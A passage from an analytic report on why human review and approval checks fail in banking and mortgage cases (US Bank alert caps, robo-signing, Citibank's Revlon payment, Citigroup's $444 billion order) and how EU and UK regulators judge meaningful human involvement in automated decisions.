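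The share of money-laundering alerts that lead to reports is hard to interpret without knowing the bank's alert thresholds. If a bank raises its thresholds so that only the most blatant cases cause an alert, a larger share of its alerts will lead to reports. The bank may seem more efficient while missing more suspicious activity. Sampling transactions just below the threshold is more informative. If investigators find almost nothing to report among them, the threshold is probably low enough.

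US Bank sampled transactions from just below its alert limits. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of those sampled over the past year had led to suspicious activity reports, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). This was a very bad result, given that reviewing orders in the merchant's review band was worthwhile even though only about 15% of them were fraudulent.

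The 50% applies only to transactions just below the limits, and those further below would probably have led to fewer reports. But the figure is strong evidence that the limits were too high, since the bank was ignoring transactions that were as likely as not to need reporting.

### How US Bank limited its queue

US Bank had configured its monitoring software to produce a set number of alerts each month. The software used 22 rules to find suspicious patterns, and the bank capped alerts from the six that produced the most. Under another policy, an account that had triggered an alert couldn't trigger another under these rules for 90 days, however suspicious its later transactions were and even if the first alert had led to a report.

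FinCEN's account includes several measurements of what investigators didn't see.

| Cause | What the bank's reviews found |
|---|---|
| Limits on alerts | 50% of transactions sampled just below the limits led to reports |
| The 90-day policy | About 6,888 "productive" alerts suppressed, in a limited review of three rules |
| Alerts left unreviewed | Fewer than 100 of more than 57,000 customers with wire-transfer alerts reviewed |

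US Bank had examined fewer than 0.2% of the 57,000, a figure that may count some customers more than once. FinCEN also found that a later review of past activity, mainly from six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led the bank to file 1,528 late reports. These covered more than $318 million of activity it had missed because of its alert limits.

The limits allowed the bank to employ fewer people. In 2012, it had more than $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators, or 32 according to the Justice Department. An employee noted that the number of alerts staff worked on depended increasingly "solely on staffing levels". In December 2009, the officer in charge of money-laundering controls had warned that staff were already "stretched dangerously thin" and projected a 47% rise in alerts.

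Every bank needs some limit on alerts, because investigators cannot examine every transaction. Spending just one hour on each of the 57,000 customers would have taken 30 investigators about a year. The merchant also keeps most of its orders out of the queue, but it can choose its thresholds by comparing the cost of errors with the cost of review. US Bank chose how many people to employ and then limited alerts to what they could handle, although it had a legal duty to report suspicious activity.

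The bank's below-threshold testing could have corrected this, and some employees wanted to lower the thresholds in response to the results. Instead, the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. FinCEN concluded that it stopped because the results showed the bank was failing to address a continuing problem.

The chief compliance officer also removed references to the limits from a draft presentation for the chief executive. The bank avoided disclosing the limits to its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which had repeatedly warned it against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff.

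FinCEN fined the bank $185 million, and the bank paid the authorities $613 million in total, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2018). FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations.

The investigators could have judged every alert correctly and the bank would still have missed the same suspicious activity, so none of this is evidence that they were careless. The catch rate counts only the cases that reach a reviewer, so a bank with a small enough queue could have a catch rate of 100%, no backlog and thousands of missed reports.

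### When AI drafts the decision

Investigators can now sign alert explanations and reports that a language model has drafted. No public audit yet seems to show how often they correct these drafts in ordinary work, or how many mistakes remain in the ones they sign.

Public discussion in 2026 has consisted mostly of warnings. Karataev (2026) argues in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks* that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence. Crosman likewise reported concern among banks, not a measured rise in missed errors.

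Drafting tools could ease a problem like US Bank's. If the 61% time saving reported for *Co-Investigator AI* applied to all of an investigator's work, a team of 30 could handle as many cases as 77 people without the tool. A bank could use the extra capacity to lower its alert thresholds and examine suspicious transactions it currently ignores.

But a bank could also keep the same thresholds and employ fewer investigators. And if investigators save time partly by checking less carefully, the bank may review more alerts but review them less well. It can't distinguish these outcomes by counting completed alerts.

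### Foreclosure affidavits that nobody checked

US Bank's investigators saw too few cases, while some mortgage employees received thousands of documents and signed them without checking the contents. To foreclose on a home through the courts, mortgage companies often had to file an affidavit stating facts about the loan and the amount owed. The employee who signed it swore to have personal knowledge of those facts.

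In June 2010, Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the mortgage company GMAC, testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, possibly as many as 10,000. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* reports that neither Stephan nor the rest of his team checked that the affidavits were accurate. They also signed them without a notary present, although the law required one for the affidavits to be used as evidence.

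Stephan's job was to read the documents for accuracy and legal justification, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. After the testimony became public, Ally Financial, GMAC's parent company, halted evictions in 23 states. The practice became known as robo-signing, although no predictive model was involved and the signers were people confirming documents that others had prepared.

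Chase had the same problem as GMAC. Beth Ann Cottrell, a Chase employee, testified in May 2010 that she had no personal knowledge of the documents' contents, only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". If her staff had checked each file, this would have been a form of delegation, but a court relying on the affidavit would still have been mistaken about who had done the checking.

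### What a minute per document can prove

The number of signatures puts an upper limit on the average time available to check each document. A month with 22 eight-hour working days has 10,560 working minutes, and the table assumes that the signer spends all of them on documents.

| Documents signed in a month | Most time available for each |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1 minute 46 seconds |
| 8,000 | 1 minute 19 seconds |
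| 10,000 | 1 minute 3 seconds |

A minute is very little time to compare a loan balance, interest and fees with a company's records. If a proper check took ten minutes, checking 10,000 documents a month would take about 1,670 hours, enough work for nine or ten full-time employees. A company could have known from its workload figures alone that one person was not properly checking them all.

The same pace could be reasonable for a different task. The merchant's fraud analysts worked even faster when they could see the model's score, and they still caught about half the frauds. But their screen showed the relevant facts together, and they could escalate difficult orders. A company therefore needs to know how long a proper check takes before it can judge whether its reviewers are too fast.

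A review can be too short to have been careful, but having enough time does not prove that a reviewer checked carefully. Stephan's pace would have allowed about a minute per document, and only the testimony established that nobody was verifying the affidavits.

According to HousingWire's *Former GMAC servicer Ally cleans foreclosure process citing defects*, an Ally official said that an internal review had found no factual misstatements in the affidavits about matters such as the loan balance, missed payments or who owned the loan. If this was true, few serious errors got through, but only because the documents were already right. Stephan's signatures added no protection against a wrong document.

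The *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) reports findings by federal regulators at the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Office of Thrift Supervision. According to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher, most mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures, had no clear trail connecting the figures in an affidavit to their own records when an employee signed it. A later reviewer would therefore struggle to establish whether the figures had been right.

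In July 2011, the Federal Reserve told the House Financial Services Committee that mortgage servicers had put timeliness ahead of quality and had not monitored workloads adequately. The servicers' internal audits had also failed to identify specific weaknesses. Both the affidavits and the audits failed as checks, since the auditors should have noticed that employees were signing affidavits without reading them.

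American Banker's *The Money Pit* reported that fourteen banks and thrifts signed orders with federal regulators in April 2011 and later began writing to 4 million borrowers who had lost their homes in 2009 and 2010. Borrowers could ask for a review of their case. In 2012, five large servicers, including Ally and JPMorgan Chase, settled with the federal government and nearly all the states.

### Small queues, fast queues and unread documents

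US Bank sent too few alerts to human reviewers. A mortgage company that gave an employee 10,000 files to read each month would be sending them faster than the employee could read them properly. On Stephan's team, nobody was reading the files to verify them. More staff would help in the first two cases but not in the third.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents contain errors, and a reviewer has 167 hours to check the documents. As in Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, so a reviewer who spends one minute on each document finds 18% of the errors in the documents checked, and one who spends ten minutes finds 86%. Suppose also that software can rank the documents by risk, and that the riskiest 1,000 contain 40 of the errors and the riskiest 2,000 contain 60. A second reviewer would double the hours available.

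| Method | Errors found by one reviewer | Errors found by two reviewers sharing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Check the riskiest documents for ten minutes each | 35 | 52 |
| Check all 10,000 documents equally | 18 | 33 |
| Sign every document without reading it | 0 | 0 |

The small queue does best here, so limiting what people see can be the right choice, but that depends on how well the software ranks the documents. If it chose 1,000 documents at random, they would contain about 10 errors, and the reviewer would find about nine. Reading all 10,000 for a minute each would then be a better use of the time.

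Each problem needs a different test. The reviewer with the small queue has a catch rate of 86% but never sees 60 of the errors, which the organisation can find only by sampling documents outside the queue. To tell a hurried reader from someone who isn't reading, the organisation could plant an obvious error, such as a loan balance 100 times too large, which the hurried reader would probably notice at least some of the time.

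Neither test would have exposed the main problem in Michigan, where investigators applied a faulty rule. An auditor who used the agency's logic trees as the answer key would have marked the investigators' findings as correct. To find the error, an auditor needed weekly wage records or other evidence independent of the agency's rule.

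## Inquiries into payment and clearing errors that passed several people

Michigan's investigators repeated an error because they all worked from the same rule. Banks have made similar mistakes with payments and share orders. In the worst cases, the people responsible approved an instruction that was wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and someone later found the error by checking a different record.

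People entered most of these instructions by hand, so the approvals were checks on human error and not on a machine's judgement.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, so it collected the company's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On 11 August, it intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million in principal, which wasn't due for another three years.

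Jesse Furman, the federal judge who tried the case, explained how this happened in a February 2021 ruling, and the appeals court repeated his findings with few changes in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2022). Some lenders were moving their share of the loan into another loan, and the easiest way to process this in Citibank's software was to treat it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Staff therefore had to enter a full repayment and send the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank.

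Under the manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields. A contractor filled in only one, labelled "principal". A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave final approval, noting that the principal was going to the wash account. All three believed one field was enough.

The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue, and staff clicked "yes". The warning did not state the amount. It would also have appeared if the entry had been correct, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

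They discovered the error while reviewing the previous day's payments. The manager at first reported that the software was faulty, so the mistaken belief about the fields persisted after the money was sent.

The formula for shared error implies that a fourth person with the same training would probably have approved this payment too. But someone who knew nothing about the software could have compared the total leaving the bank with the interest due and seen that the total was more than 100 times too large.

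Citibank recovered almost half the money, but some lenders refused to return about $504 million, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Judge Furman let them keep it, ruling that they could not have been expected to know the payment was a mistake. An appeals court overturned his decision in 2022. Citibank's lawyer told the court that six of the ten lenders hadn't known about the transfers until Citibank notified them, so a bank can't rely on recipients to notice an error.

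### Citigroup's $444 billion share order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. A tool that traders often used to build such orders was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The trader entered 58 million in the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

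Two UK regulators fined the firm a total of about £62 million. One of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks and investment firms, explained why the trader didn't notice the mistake at once. The trader checked one field that normally showed the order's value, calculated as the number of units times the index price. The price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

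When the trader clicked "Execute", a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have meant going through 40 screens. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks with one click, and chose to override.

One soft block should have been especially useful because it applied to any order worth more than $100 million in total. The order triggered it, but because the price feed was missing, the warning showed only that the total value could not be found, and it appeared at the bottom of the list. A single fault therefore disabled both the figure the trader relied on and the warning meant to catch a mistake in it.

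The last box, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", did show the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, describes what happened to the order next.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by the trader | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
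| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically once trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the order by value, while the warnings that a person could dismiss stopped none of it. The trading algorithm also limited the damage by spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

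The hard blocks applied to each stock separately, so they rejected 58 orders for being impossibly large but let the other 291 from the same basket continue. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion at the time of the incident, but the firm had never introduced it in London.

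### What the monitoring staff did

Citigroup also had people watching orders after traders sent them. The team that normally monitored the firm's own trades was on scheduled leave that morning, and a desk that usually looked after clients' orders took over the job at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up.

Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, that desk's screen received 284 alerts, each for an order of more than $25 million. The screen allowed staff to see that all the alerts came from one trader, but the desk didn't escalate them. As the market fell, staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. They learned that their own firm was the cause only after the trader had cancelled the order.

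A second team watched for signs of a disorderly market. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only a small part of the problem. The team emailed the first desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the cancellation, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

At 09:07 the trader opened a separate system that tracked the desk's overall positions, to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but the system showed one of $800 million that would gain if they fell, and it was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

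This was partly luck, since the trader was looking for a different mistake. But it was a much better check than the three earlier clicks, because the trader knew roughly what the position should be and the system calculated the actual position from the desk's trades.

### Two people miss $81 trillion

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to credit $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, traced the error to four payments to an account in Brazil, which a check for possible sanctions violations had stopped in March. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system. Its technology staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed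 to delete but didn't.

A second employee missed the error when checking the transaction, which the bank processed at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. The bank reversed the entry several hours later.

The third employee could catch the error without being more careful than the second, because an extra $81 trillion stands out in a bank's balances even to someone who has never seen the back-up screen. The second employee had to notice a long row of zeros in a field where the software always put some zeros.

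No money left the bank. Citigroup said that it could not have executed a payment of this size and that other controls would have stopped it (Estrada, 2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). That is plausible for $81 trillion, but less reassuring for an error of, say, $280,000, which could look like an ordinary payment.

### Deutsche Bank's mistaken transfers

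On 16 March 2018, Deutsche Bank transferred €28 billion, far more than it intended, to its account at Eurex, a clearing house. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers of financial contracts and hold collateral in case one of them defaults. The bank's chief executive later told shareholders that someone had entered euros instead of yen, according to Bloomberg's *Another Deutsche Bank Error Revealed* (2018). A euro was worth about 130 yen at the time, so if the number was right, the payment was about 130 times too large.

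Accounts differ on who noticed the error. *ECB asks Deutsche Bank to clarify mistaken $34 billion transfer* (Reuters, 2018) reports that the bank said it spotted the mistake within minutes. *Deutsche Bank's $35 Billion Error Boosted Eurex's Coffers by 55%* (Hadfield, 2018) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that Eurex spotted it and returned €24 billion within minutes. Both accounts could be true. The error would have been easy to see in Eurex's accounts, because the payment equalled 55% of the collateral that the clearing house had held for the entire market at the end of 2017.

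Deutsche Bank had tried to prevent this kind of error before its mistaken transfer in 2018. In March 2014, it mistakenly sent €21 billion to the Australian bank Macquarie, even though it required at least two people to look at transactions above a certain size. It responded with a system known as the "bear trap", which subjected all large payments to closer scrutiny. A source told Bloomberg that the bear trap failed to prevent the 2018 transfer, but the bank has not publicly explained why. Deutsche Bank recovered the money both times, largely because the recipients cooperated.

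### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In the Bangladesh Bank case, thieves were trying to get past the checks. On 4 February 2016, hackers used stolen credentials to send 35 payment orders, totalling $951 million, from Bangladesh's central bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The orders went through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and passed its authentication.

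Das and Spicer reported in a July 2016 Reuters investigation that the New York Fed first rejected all 35 of the hackers' payment orders because they didn't name the banks that should pass the money on. The hackers corrected the format and sent the orders again. Five orders, worth $101 million, then went through automatically, and the Fed held the other 30.

The word "Jupiter" helped prompt closer scrutiny, according to Das and Spicer's sources. It was part of the address of a bank in the Philippines where the hackers wanted to send money, and also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match is often credited with saving the remaining $850 million, but four of the five orders that the Fed paid also contained the name, so the match alone can't explain why some went through and others didn't.

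Accounts differ on why the New York Fed held the 30 orders. The bank told reporters that it had held them for sanctions review and only later considered them possibly fraudulent, SBS reported. American Banker's *New York Fed Had 'Major Lapse' in Theft, Bangladesh Says* describes an internal Bangladesh Bank document that attributes the hold to missing details about the recipients. On either account, a check designed for another purpose stopped most of the theft.

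A check for fraud might well have stopped all of the orders, because they were so unusual. In the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment instructions, fewer than two per working day, and none had been to an individual. Now it had sent 35 within about four hours, mostly to individuals. But the Fed usually looked for unusual patterns the day after a payment request. About ten employees processed the requests and might review hundreds in a day, mainly for formatting, authentication, sanctions and money laundering.

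The Fed eventually asked Bangladesh Bank about the payments, but it sent its questions through SWIFT, which the hackers had compromised at the Bangladeshi end. The hackers had also disabled the printer that normally produced a paper copy of each message, and staff in Dhaka assumed it was broken. The staff discovered the theft on Saturday 6 February, about a day and a half after the first orders, when they managed to print the messages.

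Bangladesh Bank officials then emailed the Fed, and called and faxed numbers it monitored only on weekdays. A $20 million payment to Sri Lanka was reversed because of a spelling mistake, but the other $81 million went to the Philippines, and most was never recovered. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline, according to Das and Spicer. A phone call to a known number would have been a stronger check than another SWIFT message, because the hackers would have had to control the phone as well.

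### Checking against an independent record

The table summarises who approved each instruction and what exposed the error.

| Incident | Approval before it took effect | What exposed the error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon, 2020 | Three people | Review of the previous day's payments | Next day |
| London share order, 2022 | One trader, who clicked through three screens | Separate record of the desk's positions | About 10 minutes |
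| $81 trillion credit, 2024 | Two people | Account balances | 90 minutes |
| Deutsche Bank, 2018 | Not public | The bank's own checks, the clearing house's, or both | Minutes |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Automatic for the five paid orders | Printed copies of the payment messages | About a day and a half |

Another look at the same entry didn't expose the error in any of these cases. In London, hard blocks stopped more than half of the order, but they didn't alert the trader to the mistake. Errors were usually exposed by reconciliation, which means comparing two records that should agree, such as the payments a bank has sent and the payments it owed.

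Reconciliation helps because it is an easier check. The Revlon approvers had to know which fields controlled the principal, while someone reconciling the payment only had to know that the lenders were due $7.8 million and see that Citibank had sent more than $900 million.

Comparing two records only works if the same fault can't corrupt both. In London, the value field looked like a second source for the size of the order, but the software calculated it from the number the trader had just typed. With the price at −1, it displayed the trader's mistake with a minus sign. The position system was more independent because it counted completed trades. The paper copies in Dhaka came from the system that the hackers had broken into, so the hackers could stop them from printing.

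How early an error is caught also matters. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, an average of about $100 million a minute. At that rate, cancelling the order after two minutes would have avoided about $1.2 billion of the sales. A bank can also compare figures before it releases a payment. In the Revlon case, software could have compared the total payment with a separately entered figure for the interest due and blocked the payment when the two differed.

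That would not catch an error if the same person entered both figures from the same mistaken request, because the figures would agree. A small error can also go unnoticed among thousands of legitimate transactions, although the errors in these incidents were enormous.

### Warnings that people click through

Citibank's warning about Revlon left out the amount. Including it would have been an obvious improvement, since $900 million is hard to mistake for $7.8 million, but it might not have prevented the mistake. The London trader's final warning stated an amount about 3,400 times what the trader intended, and the trader still clicked "OK".

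A warning is informative only if it appears more often for wrong instructions than for right ones. Citibank's warning appeared whenever money was going to leave the bank, so staff could not use it to judge whether the payment was correct. But the hundreds of size warnings in London were strong evidence of a mistake. A correct order for $58 million spread over 349 stocks would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, far below the soft block of $50 million per stock.

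The trader may not have taken the warnings seriously because the same pop-up also appeared for trivial reasons. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed it and sent an order with the wrong price limits. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, that trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Earlier that year, the bank's internal auditors had found that nobody in the region was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. Managers were therefore unlikely to notice that traders had begun to dismiss warnings out of habit.

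Suppose one order in 10,000 is badly wrong, and a warning appears for every wrong order and for 5% of the correct ones. A trader would then see about 500 false warnings for each real one. If the firm raised the threshold so that only 0.05% of correct orders triggered the warning, the trader would see about five false warnings for each real one and have much more reason to stop and look, but some smaller errors would no longer trigger a warning.

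A firm can use a hard block to stop orders too large to be intentional. In the two weeks after the incident, Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on the total value of an order in London and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. It also tightened an automatic control that suspends trading in a stock when its price moves too far, which it had loosened from 5% to 15% at the start of the pandemic and had not reviewed since.

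The new $4 billion limit on an order's total value is still 69 times the order the trader meant to place. If the trader had typed one extra zero, the order would have been worth $580 million and the limit would have let it through. Soft blocks are therefore needed for errors of that size. A clearer soft block might show the total value and the desk's usual order size on a single line, and report market data problems in a separate message.

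### Why incidents can't give a failure rate

All these cases became public because something went wrong on a huge scale. When a second employee notices an extra zero and corrects it, there is usually no inquiry or newspaper report. The incidents can therefore show how approval by several people fails, but not how often it fails.

Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 in 2023, where the bank processed the wrong amount but could recover the money. Former regulators and risk managers told them that errors of this size were unusual at US banks. But banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures to compare. The fall from 13 to ten could easily be due to chance.

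Even a complete count would leave out the errors that checkers caught. If ten wrong payments of this size had got past Citigroup's checkers, the catch rate would have been 99% had staff entered 1,000 such payments, but 50% had they entered only 20. A bank could tell these cases apart by logging each correction a checker makes before a payment goes out.

### What carries over to machine decisions

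These incidents provide little evidence about automation bias, since in most of them no machine had recommended the instruction. But software supplied some of the misleading information, including the −1 price and the 15 zeros. A person who reviews a machine's decision has the same problem if the screen shows figures from the faulty source that the machine used, because those figures may seem to confirm the decision.

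In an earlier incident at Citigroup, in May 2021, a software fault caused its trading system to send orders for one stock at about 600 per second. The same fault had switched off the control that should have detected duplicate orders, so the monitoring staff received no alerts, and the lack of alerts was no evidence that the system was working. The stock exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour. By the time Citigroup stopped the system, it had generated more than a million orders.

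Hard limits can apply to machine decisions much as they do to human instructions. For example, a lender could cap the total amount its model may lend in an hour and stop automatic approvals when the model reaches the cap.

Reconciliation is harder to apply to automated decisions. A clerk's payment can usually be checked against an invoice or a customer's request, but no such document shows whether a model was right to refuse a loan or flag an order as fraud. A lender can still compare totals, and should quickly notice if a model that normally refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants a day suddenly refuses 600. But if the model wrongly refuses five more people than usual, the total will look normal, because chance alone would typically move it by about 14 in either direction. To find those five errors, a reviewer would need evidence about the individual applicants that the model didn't use.

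## How courts and regulators judge whether human review counts

In the EU and the UK, an organisation's duties to the people its software assesses depend partly on whether a person really took part in the decision. Courts and regulators have therefore had to work out what a reviewer must do for the review to count, and what evidence would show that the reviewer did it.

These rules concern people who confirm a machine's decision about someone. Mistakes in payments and trades that people enter themselves mostly fall under financial regulation, where regulators assess a firm's controls as a whole. For example, UK regulators fined Citigroup for inadequate trading controls after its $444 billion share order.

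### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Declining a single card payment probably has too small an effect to qualify, but closing an account for suspected fraud may well do so.

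The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

An organisation can avoid these restrictions by having a person take part in the decision, which gives it a reason to add someone who does very little. European data protection authorities warn in their joint guidelines that organisations cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The warning is quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

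The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained its method only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it merely supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

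The court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The court also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted, because SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank would usually be unable to give one. A Dutch government letter published by the Dutch parliament notes that the ruling applies even if a person makes the final decision.

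The court didn't define "strongly" as a percentage, and a percentage alone would be a poor test. Suppose two lenders each refuse 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. An officer at the first lender investigates every application and finds two worth accepting, while an officer at the second accepts two friends and refuses the rest without reading their applications. Both lenders follow the score equally often, so a court would need evidence of how the officers reached their decisions to tell which one reviewed applications properly.

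Software that only selects cases for review is treated differently. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that authorities may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they first address the risk of discrimination and meaningful human intervention follows the selection. A fraud team's manual review queue could meet this standard, but probably not if the team confirms every flag without investigating.

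### What Uber's reviewers did

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's use of human reviewers. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team investigated such signals and that at least two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account.

A lower court accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal court did not. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person before the decision. The appeal court concluded that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act.

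Uber lost on this point because it lacked evidence, not because the drivers had proved that its employees never read the files. The appeal court considered a procedure requiring two approvals to be weak evidence of what the approvers did. The US audit regulator takes a similar view of a manager's sign-off.

In a separate ruling, the court found that the ride-hailing company Ola made automated decisions when it calculated drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. As in the SCHUFA case, a score could count as a decision because of how the company used it.

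In these rulings, the courts considered whether a review took place, but not how accurate it was. Uber would probably have won if it had shown that well-trained employees interviewed every driver, even if those employees had missed most of the software's mistakes.

### The UK test and automated recruitment

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the test into UK legislation. It added Article 22A to the UK GDPR, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

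The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, applied this test to recruitment in 2026. Most of the employers it spoke to believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the software to make solely automated decisions.

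In the ICO's case study, software rates each job candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked to confirm them. Other candidates for the same job may have received a meaningful review.

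An override rate averaged over the whole process can hide decisions that no one reviewed. Suppose the software recommends interviewing 200 candidates and rejecting 800. If the manager reads the applications of the 200 and turns down 150 of them, but rejects the other 800 without reading theirs, the override rate is 15%. The employer could cite this as proof of active review, even though 800 people were rejected automatically. A better record would give the override rate separately for each type of recommendation.

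The ICO also rejects the argument that people took part in the decision because they helped design the scoring system. Design work happens long before anyone applies, so it can't change the outcome for a particular candidate.

An employer whose review fails the test may still be acting lawfully. The 2025 Act allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information. The ICO therefore gives employers a choice between reviewing every candidate meaningfully and applying these safeguards. Employers have less reason to pretend that people make the decisions, because they can admit that software rejects candidates and offer a proper review afterwards.

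### Authority, competence, time and information

The EDPS and the Dutch authority describe in more detail what reviewers need. The EDPS uses four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues: a way to intervene, enough information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It treats time and training as organisational measures that support these conditions. The table compares the EDPS's advice with the Dutch authority's.

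| Requirement | EDPS | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Reviewers can override without fearing consequences | Reviewers may overrule the result, know how to, and do so when necessary |
| Competence | Training and clear instructions on when to intervene | Enough knowledge to make the decision and understand how the algorithm reaches its result |
| Time | Enough for the type of decision | No fixed minimum, but daily targets can leave too little |
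| Information | Whatever is needed to understand and evaluate the decision | All relevant facts, including some the algorithm may lack |
| Motive | A commitment to reducing risks to the people affected | Training that does not push reviewers towards the organisation's interests |

The Dutch authority's examples show why a reviewer needs both information and authority. In one, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for arriving late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had a dental appointment, a fact the algorithm lacked. In another, a manager sees at once that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but can't correct the error because nobody has ever told the manager how to change the system.

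Reviewers' motives are harder to inspect. The EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and demanded repayment. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debts, but many processed the notices without a proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals did not correct a discriminatory system, which also suggests that the power to override is not enough.

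Michigan's fraud investigators would probably have failed these criteria on information and authority, since they often lacked weekly wage records and had to follow the agency's rules. The online merchant's fraud analysts would probably have passed, yet they stopped only about half the frauds. Meeting the criteria makes good review possible but doesn't guarantee a high catch rate.

The ICO's *Human review* sets out what its auditors look for, which indicates what evidence a regulator might request. The ICO expects organisations to log every override and the reason for it, give reviewers independence and manageable caseloads, and have a way to reopen decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. It also suggests "mystery shopping", a version of seeded cases that uses deliberately misleading information. The Dutch authority suggests the same technique.

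Of these measures, only mystery shopping would directly show how many errors reviewers catch, but both regulators present it as optional. An organisation could therefore meet the ICO's main expectations with logs, job descriptions and training records, without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

Logs meant to show that reviewers use their own judgement can also discourage them from using it. In the Polish employment offices, a handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change. According to research cited by the Dutch authority, a trainer warned them not to correct results because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". An organisation that demands reasons only for overrides makes it easier to agree with the system. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals could reduce this problem.

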